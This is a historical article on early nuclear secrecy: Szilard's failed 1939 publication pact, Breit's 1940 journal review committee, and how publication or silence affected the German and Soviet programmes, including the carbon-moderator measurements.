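# Nuclear secrecy: the withholding of fission research, born-secret information, and the precedent for AI

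## What was there to keep secret about nuclear fission?

Nuclear secrecy is the withholding of information about nuclear fission, atomic weapons and the materials used in them. A few physicists first tried it in 1939 by asking their colleagues not to publish. During the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, on the rule that workers should learn only what their jobs required. Since 1946, US law has treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government releases it. People now cite this history in debates over whether to withhold research on artificial intelligence. How much secrecy could achieve depended on what there was to hide.

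### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into lighter ones. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles, which a nucleus does not repel) and found that the products included barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus had broken in two. They estimated that each nucleus released about 200 million electron volts when it split. The most energetic chemical reactions yield a few electron volts, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens note in *Nuclear Fission* (1986).

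A single fission has a tiny effect, but it releases neutrons that can split further nuclei. Fission became a matter for governments because this process can sustain itself as a chain reaction. *Statement of the Problem* (1945), a chapter of the US government's official account of the bomb project, describes a chain reaction as a competition among four processes. A neutron may escape from the uranium, be absorbed by the uranium without causing fission, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause another fission. The reaction continues only if fission supplies enough new neutrons to make up for the losses. Neutrons escape through the surface but cause fission throughout the volume, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. The critical size is the size at which neutron production just equals the losses.

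Whether a chain reaction could sustain itself therefore depended on how many neutrons each fission releases on average. In the spring of 1939, physicists at Columbia University in New York estimated about 2, and physicists in Paris about 3.5. If the number is 2, half of all neutrons must cause another fission for the reaction to hold steady, while at 3.5, two in seven are enough. The Columbia group thought its figure made a chain reaction only barely possible, according to Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). The true value is about 2.5, which means two neutrons in five must cause another fission.

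### Two routes to the material for a bomb

Natural uranium makes poor fuel. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons split readily. (Isotopes are forms of the same element that are chemically alike but differ in weight.) Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Fission releases fast neutrons, which split uranium-235 best after they have slowed down, and uranium-238 absorbs them most readily at the speeds in between.

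A moderator, a material made of light atoms and placed among the uranium, gets the neutrons past that dangerous middle range. A neutron loses speed quickly when it bounces off light atoms, so it is usually slow by the time it meets uranium again. A moderator must also absorb almost no neutrons, which rules out lithium and boron. This requirement also made purity a severe problem, because the limit for many impurities was a few parts per million. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious candidate because American industry already made hundreds of tons a year, though nobody had made large amounts nearly that pure. The other candidate was heavy water, in which the heavier isotope deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. Its only large-scale producer was a plant in Norway.

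A reactor with a good moderator can run on natural uranium, but a bomb cannot, because its reaction must build up extremely fast, before the device blows itself apart. There are two ways to get the fissile material a bomb needs. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium's two main isotopes are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than 1%, and in 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. The other way is to use a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into short-lived neptunium and then into plutonium, which slow neutrons also split. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. The United States used both methods, making enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

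### A bomb without a single secret

Weart listed some of the discoveries that together suggested a bomb was possible, and divided them by whether physicists published them at the time.

| Date | Discovery | Who made it | Published then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Bombardment can make ordinary elements radioactive | Joliot and Curie (France), Fermi (Italy) | Yes |
| December 1938 | Neutrons can split uranium | Hahn and Strassmann (Germany), Frisch (Denmark), Meitner (Sweden) | Yes |
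| March 1939 | Fission releases neutrons | Two groups in the US, one in France | Yes |
| March 1939 | Each fission releases two or three of them | The same groups | Yes |
| March 1939 | Uranium-235 is the isotope that splits | Bohr and Wheeler (US) | Yes |
| June 1939 to February 1940 | A reactor will work if someone finds a suitable moderator | Groups in the US, France, Germany and the USSR | No |
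| Spring 1940 | Carbon is a suitable moderator | Anderson and Fermi (US) | No |
| Spring 1940 | A reactor can make plutonium | Turner (US) | No |
| Spring 1940 | It is possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb | Frisch and Peierls (UK) | No |

Anyone with access to a physics library could read about the information in the top five rows. Louis Turner of Princeton published a review of fission in January 1940 that cites 133 works, according to the Science Bookstore's *Turner's Bibliographic Review of Nuclear Fission 1934 1940* (2013). Scientists also spoke about fission in public so often in 1939 and 1940 that "U-235" became a catchword familiar to non-specialists.

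The four unpublished results in the table are not a formula for a bomb either. Groups in four countries reached the conclusion about reactors, which suggests that withholding any one group's paper would have kept little from the others. The other three results depended on one another and on what was already in print. An accurate value for carbon's neutron absorption mattered only to someone who wanted to build a reactor, and a reactor mattered to a bomb-maker chiefly because it could make plutonium. Frisch and Peierls's result was perhaps the closest to being *the* secret. Before it, physicists who imagined an atomic bomb wrongly assumed that it would use tons of natural uranium. Weart judges that they were entirely right to doubt that anyone would soon build such a bomb. Even a reader who had all nine results would still have lacked uranium-235, plutonium and a design.

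### Four kinds of knowledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives this kind of worry a name. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Published facts can qualify as well as secret ones. Bostrom includes an "attention hazard", where discussing a well-known fact points an adversary towards it, and he warns that clumsy suppression can do the same. He doesn't weigh such harms against the benefits of openness, so calling a result an information hazard does not settle whether to hide it. That depends partly on whether hiding it would work, and to judge that, it helps to separate four kinds of knowledge.

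Anyone can measure a fact of nature, such as the number of neutrons released per fission. The physicist Louis Ridenour told a US Senate committee in February 1946 that nobody could discover a number he had merely thought of, but that if he withheld the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs, he would only be telling his listeners to find it without his help. Arvin Quist quotes this testimony in *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (1993), a chapter on the principles of classification. Quist contrasts such facts, which never change, with the date of an invasion, which a general can change if it leaks and which stops being secret when the troops land.

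Knowing that something can be done, or which of several routes leads there, is different from knowing a particular measurement. Turner's suggestion that a reactor could make a second bomb material was knowledge of the first kind. Bostrom calls it an "idea hazard" when the general idea is all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and the fission bomb is one of his examples. He adds that a demonstration alone can prompt imitation. Hiroshima was such a demonstration. The two kinds of knowledge are not sharply separate, because one good measurement can settle a choice of route, as the measurement of carbon did for the Americans.

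Design detail is knowledge of how particular people solved a problem that has more than one solution. The Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos found that the simple method it had planned for setting off a uranium bomb would fail with plutonium, so it had to develop another method, implosion. Exactly how it made implosion work is design detail. Quist calls this technical information and notes that, unlike a fact of nature, it can change, because engineers can always improve a process. It also tends to fill long reports that only other specialists can follow, so it is harder to pass on than an invasion date.

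Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and personal contact and that documents do not fully convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. One nuclear example is machining plutonium, a metal nobody had handled before the war. Tacit knowledge also mattered in earlier work that was not secret. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, its machine for accelerating particles. Yet other laboratories often could not build one until somebody from Berkeley came to help, as Michael Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters in the country, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

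If the four kinds of knowledge differ in this way, secrecy should protect each of them for a different length of time. This is a hypothesis to test against the history. Facts of nature should become known early, since any well-equipped laboratory that looks for them can find them; three groups detected the neutrons from fission at about the same time. The fact that a bomb is possible should stay secret until somebody explodes one, when everyone will quickly learn it. Design details should stay secret longer, perhaps for years, but a rival can steal them or find substitutes, so secrecy only delays the rival. Tacit knowledge should spread most slowly, though mostly for reasons other than secrecy.

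General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected something similar. He told a House committee in October 1945 that the basic science had never been secret. Other nations could repeat the hundreds of practical solutions his laboratories had found, given money, labour and time, and he called it "merely a case of relative speed". He thought the largest secret was the skill of American workers and managers, which no other country would match quickly. Some of that was patriotism, but he was ranking the same things by how long they would last as secrets.

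The order may not always hold. Finding a fact of nature requires asking the right question and measuring well, and Quist allows that such facts can stay secret for a long time where rediscovery takes much effort. A rival who gets the wrong answer may stop looking. Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. Dennis points out that a technique for copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" but now comes built into a machine that laboratories buy. A country that wants a bomb also needs uranium, factories and trained engineers. Classifying information does not keep these out of its reach, though governments try to do so with export controls. If a country took ten years to build a bomb, secrecy may therefore explain some of the delay, or very little of it.

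### Publication before 1939

The physicists who first faced these questions belonged to a profession that disapproved of secrets. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton described the ideal that discoveries belong to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the credit, which comes from publishing. He called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". Merton cited Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left important results unpublished and whom later writers admired and mildly reproached for it. Merton was describing what scientists said they believed, which may not have fully matched what they did.

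Nuclear physics in the 1930s seems to have come close to the ideal of openness. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, Lew Kowarski, who worked on fission in Paris, recalled following Enrico Fermi's research through the journals. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, departed from this norm. He thought of a neutron chain reaction years before the discovery of fission, patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists took the patent as a sign that he wanted money, and found the secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

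Long before Szilard's plan, scientists had a custom of withholding results for a while to secure the credit. In 1669 the Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens, in *Anagrammata propositionum XIV*, left fourteen discoveries with the Royal Society in London as anagrams, which he could unscramble if anyone disputed that he had been first. An author might cheat by rearranging the letters to fit a later discovery. Huygens suggested a limit of sixty letters per anagram, and the mathematician John Wallis wanted an international standard to stop anyone from reading a new meaning into an old cipher, according to the British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*.

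The news of fission crossed the Atlantic under a promise of this kind, as Roger Stuewer's *Bringing the news of fission to America* (1985) recounts. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sailed for New York in January 1939, he had promised Frisch to say nothing until the note by Frisch and Meitner was in press. He forgot to mention the promise to his travelling companion, Léon Rosenfeld, who told a meeting of physicists at Princeton the news on 16 January, the evening they landed. Bohr was distressed because Frisch and Meitner might lose the credit for their idea. Once their note was in print, he would have had no reason to keep quiet. Szilard, by contrast, wanted physicists to stay silent for as long as the knowledge was dangerous, and he could not have told them how long that would be.

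## Why did physicists fail to withhold fission results in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

Szilard wanted his British patent to make officials notice his idea and pay for research on it, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (2014) in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. He did not expect the patent to stop anyone in Germany. Officials were hard to persuade because the patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had yet observed. The War Office (1935) let him explain his idea to its research department, but then saw no reason to keep the specification secret. He was more successful with the Admiralty, to which he assigned the patent in 1936, according to Space.com's *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*. The Ministry of Supply (1949) told him four years after Hiroshima that the secrecy could end.

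A patent did not stop other physicists from disclosing their results, so Szilard needed their agreement. In 1935 he proposed a plan for sharing results privately to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, and predicted that most people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Ten years later, in correspondence with Groves about Szilard, Lindemann recalled a rather different pact, in which scientists would refuse to help use chain reactions for lethal purposes (Groves and Lindemann, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*).

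By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up on finding an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and on 21 December he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later his friend Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, told him about fission, and Szilard cancelled the withdrawal.

### New York and Paris, early 1939

Szilard thought two people were especially likely to look for neutrons from fission: Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia from Italy, and Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group with Hans Halban and Kowarski. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes asking a Columbia colleague, Isidor Rabi, to urge secrecy on Fermi. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", so he and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that ten per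 cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep results out of the journals if fission turned out to release neutrons. He said they had reached no conclusion and that he would cable if they did, and he asked for Joliot's opinion. Szilard later remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish such results, but the surviving letter is much weaker. On 4 February Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy. The French waited some weeks for Szilard's cable and then, in Kowarski's words, "simply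 published". Their note in the 18 March issue of *Nature* reported that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's team detected them in a separate experiment. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and agreed to ask for an indefinite delay if the majority wanted one.

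Then they heard about the French note. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, partly because nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. They left it to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took some weeks to decide.

### The plan of 31 March

Szilard's friends used the time to look for allies. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, sent Halban a long telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. He said that the Columbia authors had agreed to delay their papers, and asked whether Joliot would do the same. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The plan improved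 on Szilard's 1935 idea by using a journal's date of receipt to protect an author's claim to have been first, much as an anagram had done for Huygens.

Weisskopf also cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett, and Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge. Wigner admitted that American physicists would suffer if they held back alone. Blackett and John Cockcroft quickly promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In Washington, a group under Tuve at the Carnegie Institution agreed to withhold future papers on the subject. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, and through him the organizers could reach almost anyone in the country who tried to publish on fission neutrons.

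Bohr, the most eminent recruit, didn't think fission could produce a devastating explosion. He also thought it would be difficult or impossible to keep important results from military experts when so much was already public. He went along anyway, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cable him before publishing anything. According to Weart, he apparently didn't post it straight away.

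### Why the French refused

The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American science news agency, had told the press on 24 February about the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless. The Washington physicists had seen delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction by themselves. He asked whether the French were willing to wait or thought everyone should publish everything. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now.

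Weart reconstructed the reasons from documents and the French physicists' later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues also feared that others would publish first and take the credit. They hoped to develop nuclear power, and losing the credit could cost them the funding they needed. They thought reactors were much closer than bombs, so withholding results would hurt them right away and bring benefits only much later.

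They also did not believe the pact would hold. It had no precedent, and as far as they could tell, two Central European refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics had proposed it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr supporting it might have persuaded them, but they had learned from Fermi's letter only that they had a competitor. Even if every laboratory complied, they expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions.

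The last reason was a mistaken news report. On 16 March Science Service described the French discovery as a confirmation of the February announcement from Washington, but the two groups had seen different neutrons. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw this report, and they would have concluded from it that they had lost the race and that the main facts were already leaking in America.

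Joliot gave fewer reasons for refusing at the time. In a letter of 19 April, held in the papers of Joliot and Szilard, he wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and agreed with an accord in principle. But he objected that it would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of taking up the subject, and that newspapers and journals had already explained where fission might lead. He insisted that he had no other reasons. The letter is better evidence than memories recorded decades later, though a physicist turning down a colleague's appeal might well leave out any wish for credit.

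Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans joined the agreement. Smyth probably meant the Washington group's letter on delayed neutrons, which the French had complained about in their cable. If so, the grievance was real but was only part of the explanation. Weart's evidence suggests that the French would have had good reasons to refuse even if that letter had never appeared, so Smyth's version puts too much weight on bad timing.

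### A pact that one laboratory could break

Game theorists would call this an assurance problem. If every laboratory stays silent, they all get the secrecy they want and none loses credit to a rival. If one publishes, the results are no longer secret and the others have given up credit for nothing. So a physicist who sincerely wants secrecy may still publish because he doubts that the others will stay silent. The more laboratories there are, the more reason he has for doubt. If each of the others has a 90% chance of staying silent, and they decide independently, the chance that they all do is 81% with two other laboratories and about 35% with ten.

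Weart found that in March 1939 only one other group in the world, the one at Columbia, was doing an experiment similar to that of Joliot's group. A pact between the two laboratories might have been enough to withhold the neutron measurements for a while. But Joliot's group thought they had many competitors, as Fermi had told them, and the physicists could hardly correct this mistake without telling one another what they were working on.

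Joliot demanded universal coverage. If he meant that literally, no version of Szilard's plan could have satisfied him, because a pact meant to keep results from Germany could not include German laboratories. His objection is strong if the excluded physicists would soon have made the same measurements themselves, though even then the pact might have delayed them by some months. The value of that delay depended on how soon anyone could build a bomb, and Joliot thought that was a long way off.

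Szilard argued that withholding could work even if one group kept publishing. If Columbia kept quiet while Joliot published, Columbia would know Joliot's results but Joliot would not know Columbia's, so he would eventually have to agree to withhold too. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because publishing brought the French recognition and perhaps money, and both would have come faster if Columbia had stayed silent.

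Pegram decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois, Maurice Goldhaber, who knew the Columbia results, and took this as proof that the news was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi also warned that Szilard stood alone in the Columbia group. The effort to withhold the results delayed Szilard and Zinn's paper by two weeks. A notice in the correspondence of Tate and Madeline Mitchell, who handled publications for the American Institute of Physics, moved it from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue. A week later, *Nature* printed the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which helped to set off official research in Britain and Germany.

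Weart writes that the effort came very close to succeeding, which seems generous. French agreement would have completed the list of cooperating countries, but Fermi still disliked the idea, most of his Columbia colleagues opposed it, and nobody had yet had to keep quiet for more than a few weeks. Szilard did not treat the defeat as final. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense".

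### Holding papers back one at a time

When war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were both still neutral, kept publishing almost as before.

Szilard now hoped that the American government would take charge. In August Albert Einstein had signed a letter to President Roosevelt about uranium, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum to Briggs, Szilard (1939) also drew on a lesson from the spring, that young physicists who had not yet made their names would be making a real sacrifice if they did not publish. He suggested adding to their salaries, perhaps from a special fund.

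The committee did very little for months, so in February 1940 Szilard, the leading advocate of secrecy, tried to get officials' attention by threatening to publish. He had written a long paper calculating that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and he told Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and was willing to act. He then sent it to the *Physical Review* with a request to wait, and Mitchell agreed to keep the manuscript in her New York office rather than send it to the printer. Einstein wrote a letter saying that the paper would appear unless somebody stopped it, and an intermediary forwarded the letter to Roosevelt.

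When Szilard raised the question of secrecy at a meeting on 27 April, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the uranium scientists get together and impose whatever censorship on themselves they thought necessary. Weart takes this to mean that the government would do nothing. However, Szilard told Tate on 23 May that Briggs had asked him to go on delaying his own papers. This gave Szilard an official reason to wait, but other authors still had no rule to follow.

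Meanwhile Szilard approached people individually. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. Fermi and Anderson had also measured carbon's neutron absorption. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But this time Pegram sided with Szilard and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied. German physicists later got this measurement wrong.

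With his *Letter to Leo Szilard* of 27 May, Turner (1940) enclosed a draft paper on his idea for making plutonium in a reactor. He did not realize that he had described what Weart calls the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the journal to wait. Szilard could protect a result this way only if he heard about it before it went to the printer.

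### The Berkeley letter and Breit's committee

On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed uranium turning into neptunium. This was the first step on the path to plutonium that Turner had just agreed not to describe. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not connected their work with chain reactions. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

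Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed that a committee control what American journals published. He had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner, and he made the proposal in a division of the National Research Council, where he had a seat because he had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to the division's meeting in April 1940, and Weart to around the beginning of June. Breit may have spoken in April and begun writing to editors in June. In late May and early June Szilard was still asking Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, to set up a committee of this kind, which suggests that Breit's was not yet at work. Both dates fall before the Berkeley letter appeared, so the protest helped Breit win support but did not prompt his plan.

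The Council's Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. The other members were Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Wigner and Jesse Beams. When an editor doubted whether a paper should appear, he sent it to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually mailed it to all the members for comment and then told the editor the result. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and limited sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit.

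Some editors had misgivings, but they agreed. Ernest Lawrence, McMillan and Abelson's senior colleague at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The United States would not enter the war for another year and a half. Within a few weeks, Breit had stopped publication of sensitive fission research in the country.

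### What had changed

| | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| War | Germany had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia | France was collapsing; the US was still neutral |
| Who had to cooperate | Laboratories in the US, Britain, France and Denmark | Authors and journal editors in the US |
| Who asked them | Refugee physicists, mostly through friends | A committee of the National Research Council |
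| Who judged a paper | Its authors and their department | Breit's subcommittee |
| What authors received | A journal's date of receipt | The same, with a promise of later publication and thanks |

The war was the most obvious reason, and Lawrence's letter shows how far it had changed opinion. But Szilard and Anderson had withheld papers before Germany attacked in the west in May 1940. The war had also already silenced the British and French, so an American who kept quiet no longer risked losing the credit to a paper from Paris. The assurance problem had shrunk from four countries to one, the United States, where most important physics papers passed through a single journal.

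Control of the journals also meant that secrecy no longer depended on authors recognizing a dangerous result, as it had under the voluntary 1939 plan. In 1940 neither Turner nor the two Berkeley physicists recognized theirs. The members of Breit's committee knew about the withheld papers and could see how a new result connected to them. Their system still depended on an editor having doubts about a paper first, and it did not cover newspapers, which had helped to wreck the 1939 attempt. Szilard (1940) worried about newspapers in July, when he asked Lawrence to keep any discovery that plutonium undergoes fission out of the press. He added that if somebody sent it to the *Physical Review*, there would probably be an official request to delay publication.

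Authority seems to have counted for more than persuasion. Breit had no legal power over anyone, but he represented a national body, and editors could answer to such a body but not to Szilard. Pegram changed his mind about publishing the carbon figure, so Fermi did not have to be persuaded. Compensation probably made less difference, since the 1939 plan had already protected priority and Breit offered credit where Szilard had suggested money. The promise of credit still mattered to authors. When Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to print his reactor paper in 1946, he enclosed a photocopied page postmarked 21 February 1940 to prove when he had made a correction.

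Two attempts are too few to show which of these changes was decisive. Wellerstein argues that the failed first attempt still got physicists used to thinking about security and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers. Smyth calls Breit's arrangement very successful and notes that it was still nominally in force in June 1945. By then there were almost no papers to review, because most American physicists had gone into war work.

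## What did publication and silence do to the German and Soviet programmes?

Szilard had feared that German physicists would act on the number of neutrons per fission, and some did within about a week of its publication. Joliot's group put the number at about 3.5 in the issue of *Nature* dated 22 April 1939. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote independently to the War Office. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Harteck's warning that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage". On 29 April a group of scientists met under the ministry's auspices and founded what became known as the Uranium Club. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began experiments with uranium.

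Weart concludes that the French paper precipitated official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. The timing supports him on Germany, but the April initiative achieved little because the ministry had little influence and the army drafted many of the physicists as it prepared to attack Poland. Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, took over the project only on 1 September, after several scientists had written to it about military uses. It then got the drafted physicists released. The French paper probably led scientists to send some of those letters sooner, but the project got its staff and army backing because of the war.

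Without the French paper, German physicists would still have known from the March note that fission releases neutrons. They could also have read Columbia's lower estimate of about two neutrons per fission, which the *Physical Review* printed a week before the French figure appeared. The French figure was too high, so it made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Having only the lower, more discouraging estimate might have delayed the Germans by some months, until somebody in Germany repeated the measurement. Britain need not have been delayed, because under Szilard's plan British laboratories would have received the French manuscript privately. Thomson later chaired the committee that told the British government in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

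The link between publication and the Soviet programme is weaker. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Georgy Flerov and a colleague in Leningrad measured the neutrons from fission, so Soviet physicists did not depend on the Paris measurement. Plokhy dates the start of the Soviet project to May 1940 and traces it to a newspaper report, which an agreement among physics journals would not have stopped. On 5 May the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Germany had ordered its scientists to drop all other research and work on uranium. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, posted the clipping to his father Vladimir, a senior Soviet geochemist, who urged the Academy of Sciences to look for uranium. By the end of July the Academy had a uranium commission.

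Soviet officials had plenty of published physics but mostly did not act on it. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkiv, asked the defence commissar for a uranium laboratory. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), he based his case on recent research papers, "most of them published abroad". In April the head of the uranium commission rejected an earlier proposal by Maslov and a colleague for a uranium bomb, calling the practical use of atomic energy a more or less distant aim.

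### The carbon measurement

Weart writes that if physicists had published how little carbon absorbs neutrons, a figure Fermi withheld in 1940, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the same explanation and adds that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted the supply from Norway. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, also blamed Bothe after the war.

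Mark Walker, a historian who has studied the project's records, calls this a myth. In *Nazis and the Bomb*, he writes that the Germans chose heavy water because the Norwegian plant seemed able to supply their initial needs at fairly low cost. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the measurements from the German wartime reports. Physicists express how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron as an area, here in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low value.

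| Date | Who | What the value describes | Millibarns |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1939 | Heisenberg | Pure carbon, estimated from theory | 3.0 |
| April 1940 | Anderson and Fermi | Pure carbon, measured and withheld | 3.0 |
| April 1940 | Karl-Heinz Höcker, a colleague of Heisenberg | The limit above which a reactor would fail | 7.8 |
| January 1941 | Bothe and Peter Jensen | The best German graphite, measured | 9.2 |
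| January 1941 | Bothe and Jensen | Pure carbon, after a correction for impurities | 7.5 |
| Modern recalculation | Park and colleagues | The same German graphite | 7.7 |
| Modern recalculation | Park and colleagues | Pure carbon | 3.2 |

German physicists would have learned from Fermi's figure that an American measurement agreed with the value Heisenberg had already assumed. Fermi's method had errors, and Park and colleagues think he came so close to the modern value by luck. Heisenberg wrote in February 1940 that pure carbon would not be enough even at his assumed value of 3 millibarns, though arranging the uranium in layers might help. Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor would multiply neutrons about a tenth as much as a heavy-water reactor.

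The Germans were still considering carbon as a moderator when Bothe measured its neutron absorption in January 1941. Joos had called it the most promising moderator in March 1940, and in June, after a rough first test, Bothe had wanted to assemble uranium and carbon immediately. For the January test he used purer graphite from Siemens. To find out how much of the absorption came from impurities, he burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and measured the ash. The ash absorbed little, so he attributed the absorption to the carbon itself. But the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, and much of the boron had escaped during the burning. That same month Fermi burned some American graphite and was puzzled to find less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that boron was evaporating, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had not made the graphite, had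 measured its boron and told him that any such loss would be small.

Publication could have helped the Germans most with graphite. With an American value of 3.0 in print, Bothe would have had a measurement to compare with his own 7.5, and a good reason to look for a hidden impurity. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, who had worked with Joos, suggested that the impurity was boron. He found between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite and noted that boron could be lost in burning. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Everyone in the project could have read a journal article, but Army Ordnance received all the project's reports and passed them on only to those it thought needed them, so German secrecy may have helped to preserve the mistake.

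In February 1942 Army Ordnance reviewed the whole project and reported that a carbon reactor was impossible at Bothe's figure. It acknowledged the boron and said that the true value was probably lower, but rejected carbon anyway because purer carbon was "practically impossible" to produce. Park and colleagues conclude that material shortages and wartime priorities, not a scientific error, led Germany to abandon graphite. That seems slightly too simple, since the army was still quoting the wrong number, but by then the officials knew why it might be wrong and still rejected carbon.

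The Germans also had good reason to worry about supply. Joos had tried to drive boron out of graphite by heating it and failed. The Americans overcame the problem largely because a Pennsylvania oil company produced unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite. The Americans also had the authority to take over a manufacturer's production. Siemens had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940 and then had to use worse material, while German steelmakers were short of every kind of coke.

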